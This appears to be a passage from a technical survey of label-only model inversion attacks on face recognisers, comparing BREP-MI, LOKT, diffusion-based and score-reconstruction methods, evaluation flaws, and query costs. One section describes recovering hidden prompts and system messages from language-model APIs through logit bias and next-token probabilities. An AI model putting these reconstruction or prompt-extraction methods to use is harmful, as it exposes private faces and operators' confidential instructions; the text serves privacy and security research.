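The starting image seems to have little effect on the result. Three runs on CelebA with different random starting images had attack accuracies of 75.67%, 76.33% and 75.67%. These averages could hide larger differences for individual people, but in the examples that Kahla and colleagues show, different starting images also led to similar faces.

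When a model recognizes thousands of people, finding a starting image for each one can be the main obstacle. In tests by Li and colleagues, most of the 8,631 people had no match in an initial sample of 2,500 generated faces, and BREP-MI cannot begin without one. They considered it infeasible to attack every person in their setup using labels alone, and proposed that label-only attacks instead aim to reconstruct as many people as possible with few queries.

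## Rebuilding a score from labels

BREP-MI uses labels only to decide which way to move. An attacker with label-only access can also combine many labels into an estimate of the missing score and then use a method designed for score access or even white-box access.

### Averaging the labels of noisy copies

Ilyas and colleagues built such a score to make adversarial examples. Their attack sends many slightly altered copies of an image and notes where the target class ranks among the k labels that the API returns:

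R(x) = k − rank of the target class for x

The substitute score is the average of R over random changes to the image,

S(x) = E[R(x + μδ)] ≈ (1/n) Σ R(x + μδⱼ), summed over j = 1 to n

where every entry of δ is a random number between −1 and 1, μ sets the size of the changes and n is the number of copies. If the API returns three labels, a copy counts 2 when the target class comes first, 1 when it comes second and 0 when it comes third. If the API returns only one label, the simplest version counts 1 for the target label and 0 for any other. S(x) is then the probability that a noisy copy gets the target label, and the attacker estimates it by the share of copies that do.

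A single label jumps at the decision boundary, but this probability changes gradually. Moving the image slightly also moves the cloud of copies around it slightly, so only a few of them cross the boundary. This is the blurred score from the section on gradient estimates, with the label in place of pₜ. For the toy classifier and normally distributed noise of size σ, it is

S(x) = Φ(s(x)/σ)

where Φ(a) is the share of the standard bell curve below a. With σ = 1.7, this differs from the hidden confidence score by less than 0.01 for every input, so labels alone are enough to reproduce the score closely. The attacker wouldn't know that 1.7 is the right size, but any other σ would still rank inputs in the correct order. A neural network is less convenient, because its boundary bends and the share then also depends on the shape of the region around the image.

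The price is sampling error. Each copy counts 0 or 1, so the standard error of the share is

√(S(1 − S)/n)

With 100 copies and a true share of 0.5, the standard error of the measured share is 0.05. Reducing it to 0.005 takes 10,000 copies. On the toy classifier's boundary, with σ = 1.7, a step of 0.1 along w raises the share only from 0.500 to 0.523. The attacker needs about 3,600 copies at each of the two points before this rise is twice its standard error. With σ = 0.1, the same step raises the share to 0.841, and about 13 copies at each point are enough.

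Small noise therefore gives a score that is steep near the boundary and flat everywhere else. At the toy classifier's starting point with σ = 1, all 100 copies in a batch almost always get the same label, as do those at neighbouring points, so the attacker sees no slope. The same happens deep inside the target class, which is why BREP-MI uses larger and larger spheres there. The defence by Jin and colleagues is designed to produce this flatness.

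Ilyas and colleagues estimated each score from the labels of 50 noisy copies of the image, changing each pixel by at most 0.001, a fiftieth of the total change they allowed. Such small noise works because their attack keeps moving the image towards another photograph, which holds it near the boundary between labels. The attack succeeded for 90% of 100 images, with a median of 2.7 million queries. An inversion attack is meant to move the image away from the boundary, so all 50 copies would soon get the same label.

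Averaging also wastes queries when the goal is to find a direction. Each gradient estimate in this attack used 50 points with 50 copies each, or 2,500 queries. On the toy classifier, the 25 pairs of directions would leave the estimate about 63° away from w even if every share were exact. Sending 2,500 single probes in different directions from the boundary would bring the estimate within about 14° of w. The averaged score is more useful to a method that needs a number for each candidate, such as MIRROR's genetic search.

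### From error rates to a confidence vector

The formula for the toy classifier also works in reverse. If 2.3% of the copies lose the target label when σ = 2, the input is about two standard deviations, or a distance of 4, inside the boundary. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Label-only Model Inversion Attack*, used this to estimate a whole confidence vector. For each class, the attacker

1. collects images of that class, adds normally distributed noise and measures the share e that the target model now mislabels;
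2. converts this share to a distance from the boundary, d = −σΦ⁻¹(e);
3. trains a linear classifier to separate these images from others, and uses the length of its list of weights v to calculate a confidence, h = 1/(1 + e^(−d‖v‖)), where the e in this formula is the usual constant;
4. gives h to the predicted class and divides the rest equally among the others.

With ten classes and h = 0.82, for example, every other class gets 0.02.

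The second step is exact for a flat boundary but gives only an upper limit for a curved one. The third step is more doubtful. A distance of 4 gives the toy classifier's true score of 0.982 if ‖v‖ = 1, but 0.881 if ‖v‖ = 0.5. The attacker can't tell which is right from the target model's labels, because they don't depend on the scale of its logits. The estimated confidence therefore depends partly on the attacker's own images and training.

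Ye and colleagues then trained a decoder, a network that turns confidence vectors back into images, and measured the average squared pixel difference between its images and the real ones. For a recogniser of 526 people from FaceScrub, the estimated vectors gave an error of 0.221, close to the 0.219 from the true top score with zeros elsewhere. The full confidence vector, which includes the lower-ranked scores, gave a lower error of 0.179. A one-hot vector, which has a 1 for the predicted class and zeros elsewhere, gave 0.297. No version worked on CelebA, where even the full vector produced average-looking faces.

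These results are weak evidence of what an attacker who knows only a name could do, because the attacker here already had about 20 photographs of each person in FaceScrub, mostly profiles. It is also unclear how much the estimated confidence itself contributed. Training paired each vector with a random image of the same person, so the decoder had little basis for linking a higher confidence to any particular appearance.

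### LOKT: a surrogate trained on labels

The attacker can train a surrogate model on the target model's labels instead of estimating one score at a time, and then compute the surrogate's exact gradients without further queries. The obvious training set is public photographs labelled by the target model. Nguyen and colleagues tried this with a target model that recognises 1,000 people from CelebA. Running the white-box attack KED-MI on the resulting surrogate gave only 5.9% attack accuracy. They attribute this to the target model matching few public photographs to some people. Adding altered copies of photographs to even out the number per person raised attack accuracy to 9.6%.

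Their own attack, LOKT, generates new training images throughout. It trains a GAN whose generator takes both a latent vector z and a requested person y. The second network in this GAN has two outputs: a discriminator, which judges whether an image is real or generated, and a classifier, which names the person. In each round, LOKT

1. generates an image x_f = G(z, y) of the requested person;
2. queries the target model with it and records the label ỹ, which may name someone else;
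3. trains the discriminator to distinguish generated images from public photographs x_p, and the classifier to predict ỹ;
4. trains the generator to make images that pass as real and that the classifier assigns to y.

The discriminator and classifier minimise

L_DC = −E[log P(fake | x_f)] − E[log P(real | x_p)] − E[log P(ỹ | x_f)]

and the generator minimises

L_G = E[log P(fake | x_f)] − E[log P(y | x_f)]

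The two losses use different labels. Suppose the generator is meant to produce an image of Dev, and the target model labels the image "Ana". The classifier's loss uses "Ana", so the classifier learns to match the target model. The generator's loss uses "Dev", so training pushes the generator towards images more like Dev. The gradient for that update comes from the classifier, because the target model's bare label has no gradient.

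In the runs that Nguyen and colleagues tracked, y and ỹ almost never agreed for the first 5,000 rounds, and then agreement rose. As agreement rises, the generator can supply more images of people who have few lookalikes in the public photographs. KED-MI reached 42.1% attack accuracy with the classifier trained this way, compared with 9.6% using rebalanced photographs.

The attacker can invert this classifier directly or use the generator to train a better surrogate. Nguyen and colleagues generated 500 images for each of the 1,000 people, had the target model label them, and trained three versions of DenseNet, a deep network, on the labeled images. They chose DenseNet after comparing 12 networks from three families because it combined high accuracy with high vulnerability to inversion, a weakness that an attacker wants in a surrogate.

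### How labels can teach a model what is typical

The attacker trains the surrogate without confidence scores, but a gradient attack requires it to give higher scores to better likenesses. A linear surrogate does this automatically. With enough inputs labelled by the toy classifier, it learns the direction of w, so it gives higher scores to inputs farther inside the target class even though they all have the same label.

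For deep networks, Nguyen and colleagues rely on a 2017 study by Arpit and colleagues, which found that networks first learn simple patterns shared by many examples. Some of the generated images that the target model labels "Dev" resemble one another, while others have little in common. The surrogate can fit the similar images by learning a few shared features, so its confidence in them rises early. It has to learn the others more or less individually, so its confidence rises slowly. The target model also tends to give the similar images higher scores, so the surrogate's confidence ends up similar to the target's hidden confidence.

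To check this, the researchers used separate face-recognition software to measure how close each image was to the average for its person. They counted the closest 70% as easy and the rest as hard. In the examples they show, the surrogate's confidence rose faster for the easy images. They also compared the surrogate's scores with the target model's on 500,000 generated images that they had not used for training. The target model gave high scores to most of the images that the surrogate scored above 0.9, and low scores to few of them.

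This supports the explanation, but the test used images from the generator, not images that a search had optimised against the surrogate. Such a search may also find images that exploit quirks of the surrogate. Comparing the search on the surrogate with the same attack on the target model is a stricter test.

### What LOKT gains and what it costs

The table shows attack accuracy against FaceNet64. LOKT runs the gradient attack by Yuan and colleagues on three DenseNets together. The last column shows the accuracy of the same attack with white-box access to FaceNet64.

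| Target model's data | Public images | BREP-MI | LOKT | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CelebA | 73.9% | 93.9% | 99.0% |
| CelebA | FFHQ | 43.0% | 62.1% | 95.0% |
| PubFig83 | PubFig83 | 55.6% | 80.0% | 99.6% |
| PubFig83 | FFHQ | 72.8% | 94.4% | 100% |
| FaceScrub | FaceScrub | 40.2% | 58.6% | 92.5% |
| FaceScrub | FFHQ | 37.3% | 53.7% | 89.1% |

LOKT beats BREP-MI by 16 to 24 percentage points in these tests, and by 30 points against VGG16 on CelebA. Human judges preferred LOKT's image to BREP-MI's in 64.3% of comparisons. Against models defended with BiDO and MID, LOKT reached about 60%, while BREP-MI stayed below 40%.

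The difference between the last two columns is mainly transfer error, the accuracy lost by attacking a copy instead of the original. It is 5 points when the public and private images both come from CelebA, but 33 points when the public images come from FFHQ. Part of the larger difference may be due to the GAN's design. When Nguyen and colleagues gave LOKT the same GAN architecture as BREP-MI, accuracy with FFHQ rose from 62.1% to 72.3%.

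A surrogate from ordinary model stealing doesn't work as well. On CelebA, attacks using a DenseNet-161 trained with an existing method for copying a model from its labels reached 67.1% accuracy, compared with 92.8% when the same network was trained with LOKT's images.

Training the GAN took 12.16 million queries and the DenseNets another 500,000, for a total about 30% lower than BREP-MI needed for the same 300 targets. The comparison depends on the number of targets, because BREP-MI searches for each person separately, while LOKT uses all of its queries to train surrogates that cover everyone. LOKT needs fewer queries only above about 210 targets. At $0.001 per query, reconstructing a single face would cost about $12,660 with LOKT and $60 with BREP-MI.

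LOKT can't entirely avoid the problem of the first face either. If the generator never produces an image that the target model labels "Dev", the classifier has no example of Dev to learn from. For this reason, Li and colleagues, who also trained a surrogate for the label-only case, attacked only people to whom the target model had matched many generated faces.

### Letting the generator learn from the labels

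In *Unstoppable Attack*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) do without a surrogate and its gradients. They have the target model label a large public collection of faces and train a diffusion model on the results. The model learns to predict the noise ε in a noisy image x_t, given the label l and the amount of noise t. In a tenth of the training steps, it has to do so without the label. To generate a face, the attack starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes the predicted noise

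(1 + ω) ε(x_t, t, l) − ω ε(x_t, t)

where ε(x_t, t) is the prediction without the label. The difference between the two predictions reflects what the label adds, and ω exaggerates it. Raising ω from 1 to 4 increased attack accuracy from 33.9% to 55.0%. Higher values helped slightly more but made the images less realistic.

The attack produces several faces per person and has to choose among them without confidence scores. It randomly crops and flips each face many times, queries the target model with the altered copies, and keeps the faces whose copies most often retain the target label. This uses the same averaged score as before, but averages over crops and flips instead of pixel noise.

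Liu and colleagues attacked a model that recognised 530 people from FaceScrub, using photographs of other people from CelebA. Their attack was 56.1% accurate, or 38.3% without a simple brightness correction. A decoder trained on one-hot vectors reached 4.3%. The white-box attack by Yuan and colleagues reached 56.2%, but Liu and colleagues ran it without its usual gradient search, so the comparison doesn't show that labels were as good as white-box access.

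Labelling the public photographs takes about 196,000 queries, or about 370 per person, and choosing among the finished faces takes some additional queries. That is far fewer than LOKT needs, but this attack can use only photographs of strangers that the target model misclassifies as the person being reconstructed. For people with more than 750 such photographs, attack accuracy was 68.2%. The attack was also more successful against a more accurate target model, probably because that model's mistakes reveal more about a person's appearance. Attack accuracy rose to 74.8% against IR152, which classified 89.7% of test photographs correctly, compared with 83.8% for the original model.

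For some classes, the attacker may not need a collection of photographs. In *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) prompt a public image generator for each class and discard any image that the target model labels differently. This suits classes such as dogs or aeroplanes, but a public generator is unlikely to produce an accurate image of a private person called Dev.

### Recovering the probabilities of a language model

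Labels from a language model can reveal its scores almost exactly. The model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it has one logit for every token in its vocabulary, and it applies softmax to turn these logits into probabilities. A service may return only the chosen token, which then serves as the label. Some services also let the caller set a logit bias, a number that the model adds to a particular token's logit.

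*Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) showed that the logit bias setting is enough to recover the hidden probabilities. If the service always returns the most likely token, the smallest bias that makes another token win equals the difference between the two logits, and an attacker can find it by bisection. Suppose the four-person face recogniser had such a setting. Dev's logit of −1 is 4 below Ana's, so the label would change to "Dev" once the bias added to Dev's logit exceeded 4. An attacker could find this difference to within 0.01 in about ten queries, even though all noisy copies of the photograph might still get the label "Ana". The image APIs in the inversion experiments offer no such setting, so an attacker has to change the image instead.

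Morris and colleagues used the probabilities to infer hidden prompts, the instructions that an operator places before the user's text. They trained a second language model on about two million prompts to reconstruct each one from the next-token probabilities. It exactly recovered 26.6% of unseen prompts to Llama 2 and 23.4% of those to the chat version. A similar model that saw only the chat version's text output recovered none exactly. The model had difficulty with proper nouns, and in one reconstruction it replaced a Steinbeck novel with one by Salinger. Much of the information was in the probabilities of very unlikely tokens, and results were poor unless nearly all of the 32,000 probabilities were available. Recovering all of them takes one bisection per token, or several hundred thousand queries for a single step of text generation.

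In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) greatly reduced the number of probabilities an attacker needs to collect. A language model calculates all its logits from a much shorter list of internal numbers, so an attacker with slightly more probabilities than that list has entries can calculate the rest. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they estimate that about 4,600 probabilities are enough instead of 100,277. This reduction let them observe many steps of text instead of one, and they recovered 51.1% of prompts to Llama 2 Chat exactly. On a separate set of coding prompts, they recovered 60.5% exactly, compared with 16.9% for the best earlier method. System messages, the standing instructions that operators most want to hide, were much harder to recover.

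Probabilities were less useful when the inverter attacked a model it had not been trained on. A probability-based inverter trained on Llama 2 7B Chat scored 84.2 out of 100 on that model for token overlap between real and reconstructed prompts, but 37.7 on Mistral 7B. An inverter that used only text reached 61.0 on Mistral. Nazir and colleagues suspect that their probability-based inverter had learned details specific to one model's probabilities. Text can therefore be the better source when the attacker can't train on the target model. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) also works from text, but assumes that the attacker has white-box access to the model behind the service.

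Prompt recovery has a different goal from the face attacks. The attacker wants the exact input the model is processing now, and can learn an inverse from millions of examples because known prompts and their probabilities are easy to collect. Someone looking for Dev's face has no examples of it and wants a typical member of a class from the training data, so many different faces may be acceptable.

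Each of these attacks lets the attacker estimate the missing score, but the number of queries needed differs widely. Halving the error takes one more query with bisection and four times as many queries with averaging. Once trained, a surrogate provides scores without further queries to the target model, but using it more often does not reduce the error in those scores.

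## How large the measured advantage of scores is

An attacker who sees the whole confidence vector also knows the label, because the label is the class with the highest score. Such an attacker can run any label-only attack by reading the label off each answer and ignoring the rest. Label-only attacks are therefore a subset of score-based ones. If a(A, Q) is the attack accuracy of attack A with Q queries, then

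max a(A, Q) over all score-based attacks ≥ max a(A, Q) over all label-only attacks

With the same generator, query budget and computing power, the best score-based attack can't be worse than the best label-only one.

This assumes that the answers reveal the label. Most APIs return it with the score, but a system that returns only rounded scores may hide it. If Ana scores 0.34 and Ben 0.31, rounding to the nearest 0.1 gives both of them 0.3.

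The inequality doesn't give the size of the advantage, and it compares the best possible attacks, which nobody knows. A published score-based attack can still do worse than a label-only one if it uses the scores poorly. Even then, the scores can't be a handicap, since the attacker could have ignored them.

### Adversarial examples on ImageNet

The largest measured gap comes from the 2018 experiments by Ilyas and colleagues on adversarial examples, not inversion. The attacker had to alter a photograph so that InceptionV3, a network with 78% accuracy on ImageNet, assigned it to a randomly chosen class. Each colour value could change by at most 0.05. The last column uses the 2018 price of $2.40 per thousand queries.

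| Answer to each query | Photographs | Success rate | Median queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full confidence vector | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| Top class and its score | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| Top label only | 100 | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

The label-only attack needed 234 times as many queries as the attack with full scores, but the results in the three rows come from different algorithms. The search starts from the original photograph when full scores are available. With only the top score, it has to start from an image of the target class and work back towards the original, which probably explains much of the fourfold increase in queries between the first two rows.

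The label-only attack replaces each score in the top-score attack with an average over the labels of 50 noisy copies. This multiplies the number of queries by 50, and the measured ratio between the two attacks is 54. Nearly all of the extra queries therefore come from the researchers' choice to average over 50 copies. On the toy classifier, an attacker who sends single probes from the decision boundary needs only 1.57 times as many probes with labels as with scores.

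A year later, HopSkipJump used labels much more efficiently. On 224-by-224-pixel colour pictures, its median distances when aiming for a chosen class correspond to root-mean-square changes of about 0.10 per colour value after 5,000 queries and 0.028 after 20,000. The typical change therefore fell below 0.05 somewhere near the 11,550 queries that the 2018 attack needed with full scores.

This comparison is rough because HopSkipJump attacked a different network, and because keeping the average change below 0.05 is easier than keeping every change below it. It also leaves out any progress in score-based attacks after 2018. Still, most of the 234-fold gap seems to have come from using labels inefficiently.

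### Face reconstruction

The RLB-MI paper by Han and colleagues has the most direct comparison for inversion itself. They attacked three models trained on images of 1,000 people from CelebA. The table shows attack accuracy.

| Attack | Access | VGG16 | ResNet-152 | Face.evoLVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LB-MI | Scores | 7.5% | 4.1% | 11.1% |
| MIRROR | Scores | 41.3% | 57.0% | 53.0% |
| BREP-MI | Labels | 58.1% | 72.9% | 72.1% |
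| RLB-MI | Scores | 65.9% | 80.4% | 79.3% |
| KED-MI | White-box | 70.3% | 76.5% | 74.1% |

Using MIRROR to represent score access would make scores appear to lower the attacker's result by 16 to 19 percentage points, while using RLB-MI would make them appear to raise it by 7 to 8.

LB-MI is a poor test of how much scores help an attacker. It trains a decoder to turn confidence vectors back into images, and it was designed for an attacker who has the vector for a real photograph of the target. An attacker who knows only the target's name doesn't have that vector. LB-MI also doesn't use a GAN, which would help it produce realistic faces.

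MIRROR, BREP-MI and RLB-MI used the same generator in these tests, which may have put MIRROR at a disadvantage because its method of keeping faces realistic relies on StyleGAN's two-stage structure. MIRROR's genetic search also uses only the target's score, while RLB-MI's reward includes the margin over the other classes.

The comparison between RLB-MI and BREP-MI is the most useful one. Both had the same generator, and their query budgets were probably similar, since RLB-MI sends about 40,000 different images per person and the earlier estimate for BREP-MI was about 55,000. RLB-MI's lead varies considerably in the other tests, all of them on Face.evoLVe models:

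| Private data | Generator's data | MIRROR | BREP-MI | RLB-MI | Lead over BREP-MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig83 | PubFig83 | 28.0% | 40.0% | 42.0% | 2.0 points |
| PubFig83 | FFHQ | 26.0% | 36.0% | 40.0% | 4.0 points |
| FaceScrub | FaceScrub | 32.5% | 32.5% | 47.5% | 15.0 points |
| FaceScrub | FFHQ | 25.0% | 26.0% | 38.5% | 12.5 points |
| CelebA | FFHQ | 26.6% | 41.0% | 43.3% | 2.3 points |

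The PubFig83 model covers only 50 people, so a two-point lead is a difference of one person. A 15-point lead on the FaceScrub model, which covers 200, is a difference of 30 people and is hard to attribute to chance. Results for the same attack also vary between studies. Kahla and colleagues measured 63.3% for BREP-MI on VGG16, which would reduce RLB-MI's lead from 7.8 points to 2.6.

Some of the advantage of scores may come from how the final image is chosen rather than from the search. Han and colleagues generated images throughout training and kept the one with the highest score for the target class. An attacker who sees only labels would have to make extra queries with noisy or cropped copies of the candidates to rank them similarly.

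### Algorithms and generators matter more

LOKT, the label-only attack that trains surrogate models, did better than any of the score-based attacks in these tables. Nguyen and colleagues report that LOKT reached 87.3% attack accuracy against VGG16 on CelebA, compared with 65.9% for the score-based RLB-MI. These figures come from different papers, but the setups are probably close enough to compare, because the two papers report almost identical results for BREP-MI on VGG16 (57.4% and 58.1%).

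LOKT's 12.66 million queries come to about 42,200 per person when spread over 300 people, so with many targets its advantage doesn't come from a much larger budget. It does better mainly because it runs a strong gradient attack on its surrogates and its generator learns to produce images of a requested person. An attacker with score access could do the same and also train the surrogates on full confidence vectors, so RLB-MI's 65.9% is far below what scores make possible.

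The results for VGG16 and Face.evoLVe on CelebA allow a rough comparison of how much each factor matters:

| What changes | What stays the same | Change in attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Labels to scores (BREP-MI to RLB-MI, VGG16) | Generator | 8 points |
| Algorithm (MIRROR to RLB-MI, VGG16) | Score access, generator | 25 points |
| Algorithm and generator (BREP-MI to LOKT, VGG16) | Label-only access | 30 points |
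| Generator's data (CelebA to FFHQ, BREP-MI, Face.evoLVe) | Label-only access, algorithm | −31 points |
| Generator's data (CelebA to FFHQ, RLB-MI, Face.evoLVe) | Score access, algorithm | −36 points |

Even in the first row, the algorithm differs as well as the access, so the 8-point difference can't be attributed to scores alone. Still, the table suggests that an attacker's methods and public photographs have mattered more in published experiments than whether the API returned scores.

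The advantage of scores could be much larger than 8 points for an attacker with one target and a small query budget. SMILE needs 3,500 queries to reconstruct a single face, while LOKT needs more than 12 million before it can reconstruct anyone. SMILE can use fewer queries because each answer is a confidence vector, with a score for every person.

### Larger images and more people

Most of these comparisons use small images. Torp and colleagues noted in 2026 that attacks using only scores or labels had beaten only earlier, low-resolution white-box attacks, and they expect recent high-resolution ones to do better. The comparison between scores and labels also has this weakness, since Han and colleagues used only 64-by-64-pixel images.

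Li and colleagues also criticise the usual tests for covering few people and for mostly training the generator on photographs from the target model's own dataset.

Doubling the width and height of the pictures made label-only attacks much less accurate. The next table gives results from Nguyen and colleagues for models of similar design trained on CelebA.

| Attack | 64 × 64 pixels | 128 × 128 pixels |
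|---|---|---|
| BREP-MI | 71.5% | 50.3% |
| LOKT | 92.1% | 70.6% |

Both attacks lost about 21 points with larger pictures, although LOKT also used a different generator design in that test. The experiment included no score-based attack, so it doesn't show whether the advantage of scores grows with picture size.

I expect scores to matter more when the model covers thousands of people, because label-only attacks often have no starting image for a given person. But a particular score-based attack may not benefit. RLB-MI did much better than MIRROR on small images, but worse on both CASIA models that Li and colleagues tested, and it reconstructed nobody on one of them.

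### When there are only a few candidates

Scores should help less in attribute inference, where the attacker chooses among only a few values. Mehnaz and colleagues tested this in 2022 with decision trees and neural networks. In one test, the model used survey answers to predict how happy people were in their marriages, and the attacker tried to infer whether a person had watched a pornographic film in the past year. The attacker knew the person's other answers, including the true answer about marital happiness.

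Both of their attacks query the model once with "yes" filled in and once with "no". If only one of these gives the correct prediction about the marriage, that value is probably the true one, and the attacker needs no scores to see this. The two attacks differ in what they do with everyone else:

- The confidence-based attack picks the value with the higher confidence if both predictions are correct, and the value with the lower confidence if both are wrong.
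- The label-only attack takes the people for whom exactly one prediction was correct, trains a new model on the values guessed for them, and uses this model to guess the value for everyone.

The table shows how often exactly one value gave the correct prediction, and how often that value was the true one. In the Adult dataset of census records, the attacker wanted to know whether a person was married.

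| Dataset and target model | People with exactly one correct prediction | Value was true |
|---|---|---|
| Marriage survey, decision tree | 2,387 of 15,235 | 65% |
| Marriage survey, neural network | 1,011 of 15,235 | 56% |
| Adult, decision tree | 9,263 of 35,222 | 78% |
| Adult, neural network | 9,960 of 35,222 | 75% |

The two attacks performed about equally well with the same number of queries. Labels can be enough here because a yes-or-no attribute contains at most one bit of information, and the label-only attack can apply what it learns from a minority of the records to the rest.

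The comparison isn't entirely even, because the label-only attacker needs the true outcomes for everyone in the target model's training data to build its own training set, while the confidence-based attacker needs them only for the people under attack. The label-only attack therefore makes up for the missing scores partly with extra knowledge. A tie can also mean that neither attack works, as with the neural network trained on the marriage survey, where neither did clearly better than random guessing.

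The label-only attack is more practical when some of a person's other answers are missing. The confidence-based attack has to try combinations of possible values for the missing answers, so the number of queries grows quickly. The label-only attack can leave those answers out of its trained model and needs no additional queries.

Accuracy alone would have been misleading in this experiment because about 80% of the people surveyed had answered "no". An attacker who always guessed "no" would be right about 80% of the time without querying the model or identifying anyone who had answered "yes". Mehnaz and colleagues therefore also used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect guesses and 0 for always guessing "no".

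### What attack accuracy misses

Attack accuracy has a different problem in face reconstruction. The evaluation classifier is trained on the same private photographs and for the same task as the target model, so an image that fools one may also fool the other. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* compares such images to the adversarial examples mentioned earlier that change an image's content but keep its label.

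To test this, the researchers collected reconstructions that did not look like the intended person and gave them to evaluation classifiers. The classifiers still counted 74% to 98% of these failures as successes, depending on the attack and the classifier. For comparison, the researchers paired each photograph of a stranger with a random name, and the classifiers chose that name less than 1% of the time.

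That baseline was bound to be low, because a classifier with 530 names would match a random stranger to a random name only about 0.2% of the time. A better baseline would be strangers whom the target model had already mistaken for the person in question, because two models trained on the same photographs might well make the same mistakes about real faces too.

The stronger evidence comes from models that were never trained on the task. The researchers used Gemini 2.0 to compare reconstructions from 27 white-box attack setups with real photographs. Gemini put the success rate below 80% in every setup, although the evaluation classifiers gave figures of up to 98.7%. In an extreme case, a generator trained on painted portraits produced reconstructions that the classifier accepted 72.5% of the time and Gemini accepted 1.6% of the time.

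The table sets their separate BREP-MI result, given earlier, beside the white-box attacks on the same kind of model, VGG16 trained on CelebA.

| Attack | Access | Evaluation classifier | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| KED-MI | White-box | 73.1% | 69.5% |
| Logit maximisation | White-box | 90.1% | 79.9% |
| Max-margin attack by Yuan and colleagues | White-box | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| BREP-MI | Labels | 80.9% | 72.9% |

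The max-margin attack beats BREP-MI by 18 points when measured with the classifier, but by less than one point when measured with Gemini. The setups may have differed in detail, but if exact gradients add this little to the number of recognisable faces, the 7 or 8 points that separate RLB-MI from BREP-MI could easily disappear under a different evaluator. The results don't show whether they would, because the study included no attack that used scores without gradients.

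KED-MI had white-box access, but its accuracy fell by less than 4 points when Gemini judged its images, so attack accuracy does not always overstate the success of attacks with more access. The size of the overstatement may depend more on how hard an attack optimises against the target model than on what kind of access it has.

A multimodal model can also be wrong. To check Gemini against human judgment, the researchers showed each of 300 reconstructions to four people and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Of the images that people had rejected, Gemini accepted 15% and the evaluation classifier accepted 44%. (The 23% rate given earlier comes from another table in the same paper.) The wording of the question also affects the measured success rate. In one setup, three versions of the same question gave an average success rate of 29.2%, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, which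 is large when measuring a difference of 7 points.

Many papers also report the distance between a reconstruction's features and those of real photographs. This isn't an independent check on attack accuracy if the features come from the evaluation classifier, as they do in the RLB-MI paper. Attacks with very different accuracies can also have similar distances. On PubFig83, LB-MI had an attack accuracy of zero and RLB-MI reached 42%, but their distances to the nearest real photograph were 2,110 and 2,113. BREP-MI had the shortest distance of the three, at 2,074.

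Human judges support the ranking of the two label-only attacks, LOKT and BREP-MI. For each of 50 people from CelebA, Nguyen and colleagues showed workers five real photographs alongside one reconstruction from each attack. If workers picked the successful image when only one attack had succeeded and chose at random otherwise, they would prefer LOKT's image 60% of the time, given attack accuracies of 93.9% for LOKT and 73.9% for BREP-MI and assuming the attacks succeed independently. They preferred it 64.3% of the time, so LOKT's lead seems to be about as large when judged by people as when measured by the classifier. However, the workers only chose the better image and didn't judge whether either one was a good likeness.

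### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies changes only what the API returns. Zhou and colleagues conclude that no family of attacks is always the strongest, and that a fair comparison has to report the attacker's access, how closely the public data match the private data, how the generator was trained, the query budget and the cost per target. To isolate the value of scores, an experiment would have to vary the access and hold the other factors constant.

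LOKT would be a good starting point for comparing scores with labels, because the same surrogate can learn from either. Researchers could generate one set of images, query the target model once with each, and save the full confidence vectors. They could then train one surrogate on the vectors, another on the labels alone, and others on rounded scores or the top ten scores. If they ran the same white-box attack on each surrogate, any consistent difference in the results would come from the kind of answer used in training.

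That experiment would measure the value of scores for one method. To learn what a capable attacker could do, researchers would also need to tune the best available attack for each kind of access with equal effort and compare the results at several budgets, such as 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 queries per person. By the inclusion argument, the best score-based attack should do at least as well as the best label-only attack, so if the label-only attack does better by more than chance would explain, the score-based attack needs more work.

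The targets should include people for whom the generator rarely produces a match, and a failure to find a starting image should count as a failed attack. Otherwise, the experiment would omit the cases where scores probably help most. People who haven't seen the classifier's verdicts should judge at least a sample of the reconstructions.

The experiment would also need more targets than most studies have used. Researchers would need about 590 people per attack to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 72% and 79% at the usual 5% significance level. Testing every attack on the same people would reduce that number if the attacks tend to succeed on the same faces. With the 50 people in the PubFig83 model, the standard error is almost 10 points, which is larger than the 7-point difference.

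## Does hiding confidence scores prevent inversion?

The simplest defence against inversion is to return labels and keep the scores private. The argument for it has five premises:

1. Inversion needs a graded signal that shows whether a guess is improving.
2. Labels don't supply one.
3. If an attacker builds a signal from labels anyway, the extra queries make the attack too expensive.
4. An operator can notice so many similar queries and block them.
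5. Legitimate users lose little without the scores.

The published label-only attacks show that inversion is still possible when scores are hidden. It would be impossible if premises 1 and 2 were true. Premises 3 and 4 support the weaker conclusion that hiding scores makes inversion impractical, and whether they hold depends on the service. Premise 5 is about whether the protection is worth its drawbacks.

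### Does inversion need a graded signal?

The first premise is nearly right for faces. Nobody can try every possible picture, so the attacker has to learn something from guesses that fail. Attribute inference is an exception, because an attacker can try both answers to a yes-or-no question. The diffusion attack by Liu and colleagues is a partial exception. The attacker sorts photographs of strangers by the label the target model gives them, then trains a generator on the result. This doesn't require knowing whether one guess is better than the last.

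The attacker can also build the signal instead of getting it from the API. In LOKT, by Nguyen and colleagues, the attacker trains surrogate models on labels alone and gets exact gradients from them. The premise is therefore true of most face attacks only if it includes signals the attacker builds.

The best evidence for the second premise is that a label-only search can't find a starting image for many people. In tests by Li and colleagues, about two-thirds of 8,631 people had no match among 20,000 generated faces. But on CelebA models covering 1,000 people, BREP-MI found starting images and reconstructed most of the targeted faces.

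Returning only hard labels can protect one person in a database while leaving another exposed. An operator could roughly estimate who is exposed by running generated faces through its own model and counting the matches for each person. The count would depend on the generator, so a person with no matches may still be exposed.

### Are the extra queries too expensive?

Li and colleagues put the 2025 price of commercial face recognition at $0.001 or more per call, citing Amazon, Microsoft and Face++. The table uses $0.001 per call, and its last column assumes the attacker sends one query per second.

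| Queries | Example | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,500 | SMILE, one face, using scores | $3.50 | 1 hour |
| 15,000 | BREP-MI, one face, within its reported range | $15 | 4 hours |
| 100,000 | MIRROR's setup queries, using scores | $100 | 28 hours |
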